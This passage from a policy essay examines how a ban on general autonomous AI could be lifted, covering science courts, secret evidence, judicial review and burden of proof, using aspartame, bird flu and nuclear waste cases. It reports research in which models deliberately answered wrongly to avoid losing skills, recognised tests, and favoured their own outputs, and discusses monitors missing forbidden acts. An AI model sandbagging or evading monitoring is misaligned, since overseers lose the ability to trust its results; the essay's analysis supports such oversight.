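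Hayes was probably right about the tumours. A 2006 study of about 470,000 older Americans by Unhee Lim and colleagues found no link between aspartame and brain cancer. His procedure is harder to defend, because he also relied on a Japanese study that arrived after the board had decided and that the participants had not critiqued. An AI certifier should send important new evidence back to the judges before anyone relies on it.

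The law required Searle to prove with "reasonable certainty" that aspartame was harmless. Two people could therefore interpret the rat data similarly and still disagree about whether it met that standard. A written exit criterion for an AI ban would have the same problem unless it stated the required certainty as a number.

### Would negotiation work better?

The legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff thinks the aspartame board failed because it kept the science too far from the policy. In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993), she compares the board with an expert panel on sulfites, preservatives that can cause severe allergic reactions. The sulfite panel first recommended warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, food companies and scientists, it decided labels were not enough and advised banning sulfites on some foods, such as fresh produce in salad bars.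 The FDA agreed, and there was little opposition.

Jasanoff's criticism of the aspartame board is not entirely fair, since the FDA had asked the board whether to allow the sweetener. She also judges procedures partly by whether people accepted the outcome, which doesn't show whether it was correct. Negotiation suits questions such as which foods to cover, because each side can give something up, but it is less suited to questions such as whether an AI system disables its own monitoring, because a compromise between yes and no would still be wrong. Good relations don't guarantee a correct result either. Boeing and the aviation regulator got on well during the certification of the 737 MAX, two of which later crashed.

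### One AI claim in a science court

Suppose a developer claims "this system will not act against its operators when unobserved". The court would first need a list of forbidden acts, such as switching off logs, copying the system's files elsewhere, or lying about a failed task. It would also have to change "when unobserved" to "when it believes nobody is watching", because somebody records every test.

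The claim then divides into at least four factual questions. The filings and numbers in this table are invented.

| Question | Developer's advocate | Opposing advocate | What the judges could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it commit a forbidden act when it seems to be unobserved? | Never, in 30,000 trials | The list omits deliberately poor work | The rate for listed acts in such trials is probably below 1 in 10,000 |
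| How often does it recognise a trial as a test? | Its written reasoning mentions testing in 5% of trials | Measurements of its internal activity suggest 90% | Which method is more accurate, if researchers have checked both on known cases |
| Would monitoring catch a forbidden act? | It caught 95 of 100 that testers planted | Testers planted only acts they had thought of | The detection rate for acts of those kinds |
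| Will it behave the same way in real use? | The trials copied customers' tasks | No trial gave it control of anything valuable | Probably nothing definite |

The second question matters most. If the system recognised 90% of the trials as tests, only the other 3,000 show how it behaves when it thinks it is unobserved. The judges could then say only that the rate of forbidden acts is probably below 1 in 1,000. A system that did a million tasks a day could commit up to 1,000 forbidden acts a day without contradicting that finding. The deciding authority would have to judge whether this is acceptable.

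Cross-examination could reveal facts that a written safety case omits. The opposing advocate might ask an engineer whether developers had trained the system on tests similar to those in the safety case, or how many earlier versions had failed them. Some answers would be too dangerous to give in open session.

The judges could not find that the system "will not" do something, because that is a prediction about situations nobody has tested. They would put it on the list of questions that nobody can yet answer, and the law would have to specify what happens to the system as a result. If the developer has the burden of proof, as Searle did, the system stays banned.

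### Do opposing experts change their minds?

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long argument brings experts closer together on AI. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that over eight weeks the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

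The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was an independent evaluator concluding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a hearing will produce scientific consensus. It is less of a problem for a science court, which has to inform the judges but doesn't need to change the advocates' minds. The participants were also arguing about the rest of the century, whereas a court would examine one system and its test results. Their debate took place three years before AI agents began breaking into real companies' systems.

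Other research suggests that debate can help judges who know less than the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), AI models argued for opposite answers to questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they heard no arguments. But the judges could see which of the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine, whereas in an AI hearing the developer controls most of the evidence.

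### Does the decision-maker understand the findings?

Even accurate findings are not much use to an official who doesn't understand them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that developers increasingly use AI to write safety documents, which can look coherent even when no one really understands them. They propose that the decision-maker sign a statement that their understanding is sufficient, and list what they don't understand and whether it matters. Tests would check whether the decision-maker can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what the system would do, challenge the argument, and revise it when new evidence arrives.

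They tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They considered the danger of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. Working through the case led them to change the system and the safety argument as well as the paperwork, which is a good sign. But nobody has taken the tests yet, so there is no evidence that officials who understand would score better than those who don't. A science court could still use the idea by having both advocates question the deciding official in public before the decision.

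### AI systems as judges

AI systems could read millions of test records that human judges never would, and they would be useful for finding contradictions in an advocate's filings, which the judges could then check. Letting AI decide whether a safety argument is sound is much riskier.

An AI judge might favour documents written by the same model. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that AI models tended to score their own summaries of news articles above those by other models or by people. Part of the gap might reflect real differences in quality, but the preference grew when the researchers trained models to recognise their own work. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be fairer. Still, if a developer used AI to write its safety case, the court should not use the same model to judge it.

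An AI judge might also do poor work on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test along with documents stating that developers would remove the models' arithmetic skills if the scores were very high. Some models deliberately gave wrong answers. An AI judge could ignore evidence if the finding would affect it or similar systems.

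A certifier could test the AI for both problems by mixing flawed safety arguments written by different models in with the real ones, and by giving the AI the same evidence with and without any mention of a ban. Passing these tests would not be enough to justify letting the AI decide, because it could recognise the planted arguments and check them more carefully than the real ones.

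## Confidential and hazardous evidence

Some of the most important answers in a science court would be too valuable or too dangerous to make public. A certifier might therefore announce that a ban on general autonomous AI can be eased while withholding much of the evidence. The people exposed to the risk would have to take the decision on trust. How much must stay secret, and for how long, depends on the reason for secrecy.

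### Four reasons for secrecy

Trade secrets are the easiest confidential evidence to protect. A developer may not want to reveal how it trained a model, because competitors could copy the method. American courts routinely handle this problem in patent cases by letting the other side's outside lawyers and experts read a company's source code, often on a computer with no internet connection, while keeping it from the other side's employees. An AI certifier could impose similar restrictions, with penalties for leaks. Companies tend to label too much as secret, so a developer should have to justify each deletion from the public record, and most deletions could expire after a few years. The exception is a method for building a banned system, which would be hazardous as well as valuable.

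State secrets might include how a spy agency learned that a foreign laboratory was cheating. The government that holds such a secret may also want the ban lifted or kept, so somebody outside its control needs the power to read the material and challenge the need for secrecy. This is difficult under a treaty because intelligence agencies often share information on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission. Scher and colleagues note that this condition can keep the information even from oversight bodies. Judges hearing an appeal might be unable to read the intelligence behind the decision.

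Tests lose their value once the developer or the AI system knows their contents. Suppose a system would fail 10% of a set of tests it had never seen. If 60% of the tests leak and the developer trains the system to pass those, it will fail only about 4% of the set. The certifier can keep the tests secret until it replaces them, then publish the old ones. To show that it did not alter a test to get the result it wanted, the certifier can publish a digital fingerprint of the test file before testing. When it later releases the file, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint.

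Hazardous findings are the hardest to handle because publishing them cannot be undone. A tester might find a way to make a system explain how to produce a dangerous virus. If the developer can fix the fault, the certifier can publish the details later. Software researchers usually wait 30 days after a fix becomes available, according to *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits. If nobody can fix the fault, the details may have to stay secret indefinitely, but the certifier can still announce that the system failed and what kind of harm it could do.

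### What outsiders can check

Several working methods let some people examine secret evidence on behalf of everyone else.

| Method | Who sees the evidence | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary with a restricted annex | Officials, and perhaps a committee of legislators | Whether the conclusion follows from the facts in the summary, but not whether those facts are true or complete |
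| Cleared reviewers from opposing camps | Experts chosen by supporters and opponents of the ban | Whether people who usually disagree reached the same finding |
| Closed hearing with a special advocate | The judge, the government's lawyers and one cleared lawyer for the excluded side | That somebody argued against the government, and the reasons the judge can publish |
| Access to a model without a copy | Testers working on the developer's premises or over a remote connection | Whether independent testers could reproduce the developer's results |
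| Delayed publication | Everybody, eventually | The evidence itself, but only after the decision has taken effect |

Cleared reviewers are probably the best of these for a decision to lift the ban, because agreement between a developer's ally and a campaigner for the ban is hard to dismiss. But the government usually decides who gets a security clearance. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bombs and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department voided that decision in 2022 because the process had been flawed. An AI law could let each camp nominate several reviewers and let a court hear complaints about refused clearances.

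Special advocates are security-cleared lawyers who represent someone the court has excluded from part of a case. Britain introduced them in 1997 for deportation cases involving national security, and a 2013 law extended closed hearings to civil claims generally. The advocate reads the secret evidence, cross-examines witnesses and argues for more disclosure. After reading the secret evidence, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the excluded person without the court's permission. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects under restrictions called control orders must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocate effectively.

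A special advocate could represent a group that opposed lifting an AI ban, or a developer that had failed a secret test. But in 2011 many of Britain's special advocates told the government that closed hearings were inherently unfair, and complained that in practice they could not call expert witnesses. That would be a severe limitation in an AI case, because a barrister working alone is unlikely to notice that a measurement of a model's internal activity is unreliable. The advocate would need security-cleared engineers.

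Letting testers use a model without giving them a copy protects its files, but the developer still controls the computers. The developer could connect testers to a safer version of the model, limit how many tests they run, or record the tests and train on them. The certifier could check the model's digital fingerprint to detect a substitution, and could forbid the developer from recording the tests.

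### Secrecy in the draft texts

Two of the published proposals for a ban contain rules on secret evidence. Under Article XIII of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, officials of the treaty's technical body would test AI models at secure sites. They could choose to tell member governments which tests they had run, and to give them a summary. The details would be "secret by default", as MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty puts it. The body's head could release them to governments or the public if this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

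This rule works better for warnings than for decisions to relax the ban. If tests showed that permitted models were becoming dangerous, publishing the results could clearly reduce the risk. If tests seemed to show that the training limit could safely rise, the head of the technical body might see no such reason to publish, even though outsiders could find mistakes if they saw the evidence. Other countries would also know much less than the United States and China, which would see everything the body has.

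The treaty makes some use of rival reviewers. According to MIRI, training runs large enough to need monitoring would require approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and the technical body's staff could examine training data there without taking it away. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency must protect industrial secrets yet publishes regular, detailed reports. But their proposed ban on publishing prohibited research could silence a scientist who found a flaw in the certifier's reasoning, if explaining the flaw meant describing a way to make AI more capable.

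The British bill drafted by ControlAI is stricter about tests. Under section 25, an inspector could make a developer provide access to an AI system, then test it without letting the developer watch or record, except where the inspector needed technical help. The inspector could also forbid the developer from keeping the test's design, content or detailed results. These rules would make it hard for a developer to train a system to pass, but also hard to correct a fault or argue that the test was wrong.

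The Home Secretary could disclose only "high-level or aggregated conclusions" from these tests, and only in a form that did not reveal how the tests worked. The section has no exception for old tests or for Parliament. If a government asked MPs to repeal the ban because a system had passed the tests, they might have to vote with little more evidence than the minister's assurance.

Section 35 would let the minister move material from an annual report on international AI risks into a restricted annex if it could harm national security, foreign relations or the fight against serious crime. The minister could share the annex with other governments, but would not have to show it to any committee of Parliament. Section 34 would provide better oversight of the government's emergency plans, because Parliament would get a summary and its Intelligence and Security Committee would get the full plans.

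Even a committee with full access may be unable to tell the public what it knows. The Intelligence and Security Committee sent a report on Russian interference in October 2019 to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, who did not clear it for publication until just after that December's general election. An AI law could give the government a fixed number of days to request deletions, after which the committee could publish.

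### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two research teams made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus rarely passed from person to person. The US government, which had funded the work, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether journals should publish it.

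The board decided unanimously that the journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. It announced this in December 2011 and explained that the possible harm was unusually large. It also wanted a system for giving the details to scientists and health officials who needed them. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, flu researchers and officials concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

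On 30 March 2012 the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. The board gave several reasons:

- The revised papers did not seem to give anyone the immediate means to cause harm.
- Knowing the mutations might help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds.
- Countries were more likely to cooperate against a pandemic if scientists shared information freely.
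- The US government had just introduced a policy for reviewing risky research earlier.

Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets infected through the air did not die. One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to officials that they had designed the meeting to produce this result. He also thought the board's classified security briefing was badly incomplete. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to the journal. Both papers were out by the end of June.

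New evidence justified some change of mind, and nobody is known to have misused the papers. But the board had also lost its preferred option of sharing the details with selected people, because no system existed for doing so. An AI certifier would need to build one before it received its first dangerous finding. The margin on Fouchier's paper, 12 votes out of 18, was also thin for a step that nobody could reverse. That is two thirds, while the 15-member panel in the earlier example needed four fifths for reliable approval.

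### The December 2026 encryption warning

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But one of the three, the National Security Agency, told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that the warnings caused confusion and that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

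Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that it was new and valid and that there was no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

The companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, identified themselves in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in algorithms while testing unreleased models, according to the statement. The companies had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

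The British confirmation makes it very unlikely that the discovery was a mistake or a publicity stunt, because a specialist agency risked its reputation by confirming it. The companies are also moving their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than planned, which is further evidence that the discovery is real. But the British agency learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and it is unclear whether its own mathematicians reproduced the result.

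That matters a good deal. Suppose half of such claims are true and an agency confirms 95% of the true ones. If it checks the mathematics itself and confirms only 2% of false claims, its confirmation raises confidence in a claim from 50% to 98%. If it relies mostly on its partner's account and confirms 20% of false claims, confidence reaches only 83%. (These figures are invented.)

The confirmation is also stronger evidence that the weaknesses were real than that the public was safe. Officials had little reason to invent a problem, but they would have wanted to prevent panic even if the danger were greater than they admitted. A certifier that lifted an AI ban on the basis of secret evidence would be reassuring the public, so a similar confirmation from a friendly government would be weaker evidence. A legislature could forbid lifting the ban mainly on evidence the public cannot see. It could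 still let secret evidence justify keeping the ban, if reviewers from both camps re-examined that evidence every year.

In March 2026, Google researchers reported that a quantum computer could break a common form of encryption with far fewer resources than earlier estimates suggested. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) withheld the method but published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a claim is true without revealing why. A program had tested a key part of the secret method on 9,024 random inputs and counted the resources that part used. The proof let anyone verify that the program had run and what it had found.

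Trail of Bits found faults in Google's program and used them to produce a valid-looking proof of a false claim. Google corrected the program, and the faults did not affect its scientific conclusions. The method still stayed secret for only a few days, Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*. Announcing that a problem has a solution encourages other people to look for it, and the December announcement may have the same effect. A certifier could use this kind of proof to show that a model had passed a specific set of secret tests, but not that they were the right tests.

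In the encryption case, the government kept decisions secret as well as evidence. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that AI companies had been discussing the matter with officials since the summer and that the administration asked them to pause this line of work. He adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thinks the government and the companies handled the encryption problem well.

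Officials who can block a model in secret can also allow it later in secret, and nobody outside would know there was a decision to challenge. A law on ending an AI ban could require the certifier to publish every application, the criterion applied, the result, the vote and the kind of evidence withheld. In nearly every case, the certifier could publish this without helping an attacker.

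## Appeal and judicial review

When a certifier publishes its decisions, people who disagree can challenge them. In an appeal on the merits, they argue that the decision was wrong, and a different body weighs the evidence and can substitute its own decision. In judicial review, they argue that the decision was unlawful. A judge asks whether the certifier stayed within its powers, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons, and may uphold a decision that the judge would not have made.

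Britain has tried both merits appeals and judicial review for decisions by Ofcom, its communications regulator. Until 2017, companies could appeal on the merits to a specialist tribunal. Parliament then told the tribunal to apply the standards of judicial review instead, because ministers thought the appeals were slow and let large companies delay regulation. Merits appeals on AI would also need a second body about as expert as the certifier, and few people have that expertise.

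### How closely judges would look

American judges can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court applied this test to the Reagan administration's decision to cancel a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The administration had cancelled the rule because carmakers planned to fit automatic belts that people could detach. The Court held that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone, and that cancelling a rule needs as good an explanation as making one. An agency that ended an AI ban would likewise have to explain why it had rejected obvious alternatives, such as permission for a single system.

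Judges are much less demanding about technical predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, decided the same month, the Supreme Court upheld, without a dissent, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that its licensing boards assume permanently buried nuclear waste would not leak. The Court held that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". No repository has opened yet, so nobody knows whether the prediction was right. Courts would give similar deference to a finding that an AI system will, or will not, stay under control.

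Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, rather than accept an agency's reasonable reading as they had for forty years. They still defer to agencies on facts and on policy choices that Congress has left to the agencies. If an AI law let the ban end once systems were "controllable", a court would decide what that word meant and the agency would decide whether the evidence met the definition. Congress could avoid some of this uncertainty by defining the word or expressly authorizing the agency to define it.

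A statute can also make a scientific panel's findings enforceable. Congress required the radiation standard for the planned Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository to be "based upon and consistent with" advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy found that the greatest danger might come hundreds of thousands of years from now, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied its standard for only 10,000 years. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out that limit in 2004, and the EPA later extended it to a million years. If the law had also required the FDA's drug approvals to be consistent with its advisers' findings, the approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab would have been much easier to challenge.

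In the same 2004 case, the court refused to consider Nevada's objections to the choice of site because Congress had since approved it by joint resolution. A disadvantage of having Congress confirm an agency's finding is that judges can do little about errors in it after the vote. British courts can strike down regulations even after both Houses have approved them, but not an Act of Parliament. They intervene if a minister misreads the law, acts unfairly or makes a decision that no reasonable minister could make. They defer to scientific predictions about as much as American courts do.

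### Stopping a lift in time

A developer could start training on the day it got permission and finish within months, while an American court case against an agency often takes a year or more. If the developer had published the model's files by then, a ruling for the challengers could come too late to have any effect.

Courts can order a stay, which suspends a decision until they rule on it. American judges consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and how a stay would affect other people and the public. Opponents of lifting the ban would struggle to show that they are likely to win, because they would be disputing a technical prediction on which the court defers to the agency. In 1993 English courts let British Nuclear Fuels test a new reprocessing plant at Sellafield with uranium while Greenpeace's challenge was pending. Greenpeace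 lost, but even if it had won, the tests would already have contaminated the plant.

Developers can get quick relief more easily because lost revenue is simple to show. The US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some military and surveillance uses of its models. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in the case, reports that the sanctions would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars and that a court blocked them before they took effect.

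A law could correct this imbalance with an automatic stay. Under British procurement law, for example, if a losing bidder sues within a short standstill period, the public body can't sign the contract until the court allows it. For an AI permission, the gain from a short stay could easily exceed the loss. Suppose wrongly lifting the ban would do nine times as much harm as correctly lifting it would do good, and a 90-day delay loses 2% of that good. The stay is worthwhile if the chance that it will let the court stop a wrongful lifting exceeds about 1 in 450 (0.02 / 9.02). If opponents could extend the delay to three years, the chance would have to exceed about 1 in 40.

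The automatic stay should therefore be short, and a judge should have to find that the challenger has a serious case before extending it. Challengers should have to sue within a few weeks, in a single court, and raise only objections they have already put to the certifier. People could still sue only to cause delay, but these limits would make it hard to do so repeatedly.

To have standing to sue in federal court, a challenger must also show a concrete injury that the decision caused or will soon cause, and that a ruling could remedy. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors opposed to abortion challenged the relaxation of restrictions on the drug mifepristone. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing because they neither prescribed the drug nor suffered any injury from it. People whose only objection to lifting an AI ban was that it was reckless could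 fail for the same reason.

A small risk of injury can be enough to sue if someone can calculate it. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, after an expert estimated that the exempted use would give two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members skin cancer. Many estimates of the risk from advanced AI are far higher, but they rest on judgement instead of an accepted model, and a court might call them speculative. Congress cannot abolish the injury requirement, but it could create an appeal board inside the agency to hear people whom the courts would turn away. British judges already allow responsible campaign groups, such as Greenpeace, to sue.

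### Making an authority decide

Developers who want a ban lifted may never get a decision they can challenge. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization that the European Union had stopped approving genetically modified crops. The EU had an approval procedure and had never formally declared a ban, but in June 1999 five member governments had said they would block approvals until new rules on labelling and tracing were in place. Officials let applications stall.

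A WTO panel ruled in September 2006 that the EU had in practice operated a moratorium on approving genetically modified crops, which had caused "undue delay" in 24 of the 27 product approvals in dispute. The EU had argued that the science was still developing. The panel replied that a regulator in doubt could refuse an application, or approve it with conditions and revise the decision later. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe or order the EU to approve any.

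The EU had resumed approvals in 2004, so the ruling came too late to end the general moratorium. In 2015 the EU made it easier for its members to ban these crops on their own territory. An AI developer that won a similar case would be entitled to a decision, which could still be a refusal.

A court can order an agency to resume a stalled review, as the D.C. Circuit did in *In re Aiken County* (2013). The Energy Department had applied in 2008 to build a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. By law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had three years to decide, or four if it explained the delay, but it suspended its review in 2011, citing a lack of money. South Carolina, Washington state and others who wanted the waste moved went to court. The judges waited a year to see whether Congress would settle the matter, then ordered the NRC to resume.

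Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote for the majority that the NRC was "simply flouting the law" and that disagreeing with Congress's policy was no excuse, according to extracts in the Washington Examiner's *The D.C. Circuit Goes Nuclear*. The NRC had at least $11.1 million left, which the court knew was not enough to finish. Judge Merrick Garland dissented because he thought the order would achieve nothing useful.

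He was partly wrong, because the staff used the money to finish their safety report in January 2015. They found that the application met the safety rules but that the department lacked the necessary land and water rights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Yucca Mountain* (2015). But more than 14 years after the last legal deadline, the NRC still has not decided on the licence. It cannot do so without a hearing, and the hearing is still suspended, according to the NRC's *High-Level Waste Disposal*. The agency's judges had admitted about 300 disputed points before they stopped, and Congress has provided no more money for the review. Nevada, which opposes the repository, also tried to get the hearing reopened so that it could argue that the application was unsafe, but it failed, according to the Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects.

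A law on ending an AI ban should therefore fund the certifier in advance, perhaps from application fees, so that a legislature cannot stop a review by withholding money. It should also say that the certifier "shall decide" by a set date. American courts can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, but a vaguer duty to keep the ban under review would give them little to enforce.

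Under English planning law, if a council doesn't decide on a building application in time, usually eight weeks for a small project, the applicant can appeal as if the council had refused. An AI law could also treat a missed deadline as a refusal, which the developer could challenge while the ban stayed in place.

Developers also need a right to reapply, since a system that fails one year may pass after more work. They should have to bring materially new evidence each time. Otherwise an unsafe system could eventually pass just because its developer kept reapplying, as the example of the 15-member panel showed.

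### The burden of proof in Anthropic's draft bill

Which side bears the burden of proof can matter more than how closely a judge reviews the decision. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 puts the burden on the government, which would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, because it could not block one itself.

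Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. This would remove the protection that *Baltimore Gas* gave to regulators' technical predictions. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

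Suppose the evidence suggests a 20% chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. If the government had to prove that a catastrophe was more likely than not, the usual standard in American civil cases, it would lose and the model would stay available. If the applicant instead had to show with 99% confidence that the model was safe, the applicant would lose. The two rules give opposite results for any risk between 1% and 50%. The word "imminent" makes the government's task even harder, since a model might take years to cause a catastrophe.

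Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft by saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. The company has reason to worry, because the government has sanctioned it before. Cimino also said the bar should not be so high that the government never uses the power, and he compared the draft to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers.

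Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that workplace accidents are ordinary risks, whereas losing control of AI could be permanent. He wants the government to block a model first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards. American law already lets a federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger order miners out at once, and the mine's owner can challenge the order later. To close a dangerous factory, however, officials generally need a court order first, which a judge can grant for up to five days without hearing from the owner.

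The mining approach suits AI better, partly because the developer has the model and its logs, while the government would depend heavily on evaluators whom the developer could choose and pay. Making the government prove its case rewards a developer for knowing little about its own system or withholding what it knows. If the applicant has to prove safety, as with a reactor design, missing evidence counts against the applicant.

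Blocking a model first and reviewing the decision later is fair only if the review is prompt. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to require Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of that law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the government had shown little sign of a reasoned or transparent process. Congress has exempted most decisions under export control law from the "arbitrary and capricious" test. An AI law could let the government block a model for two weeks, for example, and then require the government to defend the order in court.

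Assigning the burden of proof is simpler under a ban on general autonomous AI than for models already on sale, because the activity is illegal until somebody permits it, so the burden falls on the applicant. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. Legislators would mainly have to ensure that the burden didn't shift during a challenge. A court reviewing a refusal should ask whether the certifier had good reason to find the evidence inadequate, and should not require the certifier to prove that the system was dangerous.

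### Should a court be able to lift the ban?

A court that finds a refusal unlawful usually sends the application back for a fresh decision. This is sensible for AI, because a certifier may have reasoned badly about a system that is unsafe. But it also allows the certifier to keep refusing for new reasons and the developer to keep suing, indefinitely. After a second unlawful refusal, a court could send the application to a newly appointed panel with a fixed deadline.

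English law lets the High Court substitute its own decision for that of a lower court or tribunal, but only if the original decision contained a legal error and only one decision would have been possible without that error. An AI law could copy this power for narrow, measurable questions, such as whether a training run was below the legal limit. It shouldn't let a judge find that a system is controllable, because that would turn judicial review into an appeal on the merits, heard by a judge with no technical staff.

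If a court finds a decision to lift the ban unlawful, the law should require the court to suspend it. American courts sometimes leave a flawed agency decision in force while the agency repairs its reasoning, to avoid disruption. If a court did this with a permission to train an AI, the developer could finish training before the agency had repaired its reasoning.

### Who could hear an international appeal

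The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it took four years to decide the whaling case, though it can order temporary measures sooner. The Security Council is responsible for enforcing the court's judgments, and any permanent member can veto enforcement. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment Nicaragua had won against it.

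The WTO's system is more specialised but easy to obstruct. Its appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to a body with no judges, which leaves the case unresolved.

An AI treaty could have its own judges and technical assessors, appointed before any dispute arises and kept in office until their successors take over. They would need to act within weeks on a request to suspend the lifting of the ban. International judges can work that fast. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took less than a month to rule on Ireland's request to stop a British plant at Sellafield from making nuclear fuel. It declined to stop the plant but ordered the two governments to consult each other.

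The treaty would also have to say who may appeal. If only governments could, a developer would need its own government to take up its case, and citizens of the country lifting the ban would need a foreign government to take up theirs. National courts might not be able to help them. In the methyl bromide case, the challengers argued that the EPA had ignored conditions that the ozone treaty's members had set in later decisions. The D.C. Circuit held that those decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. Unless Congress wrote the treaty body's findings into a statute, an American court might be unable to stop the government from lifting the ban after the treaty's certifier had refused to approve it.

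## Relaxing restrictions in stages: recombinant DNA after Asilomar

A wrong decision about AI would be easier to correct if each permission were narrow. The best-documented example of easing restrictions in small steps is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different species. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop some of this research. By 1982, most recombinant DNA experiments in the United States were exempt from federal rules.

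### From a moratorium to containment

In a typical experiment, researchers inserted foreign DNA into a bacterium, which copied the DNA each time it divided. Most researchers used *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, so a harmful gene could conceivably have spread from a laboratory worker to the public.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". Many scientists protested, but all observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers'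 Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

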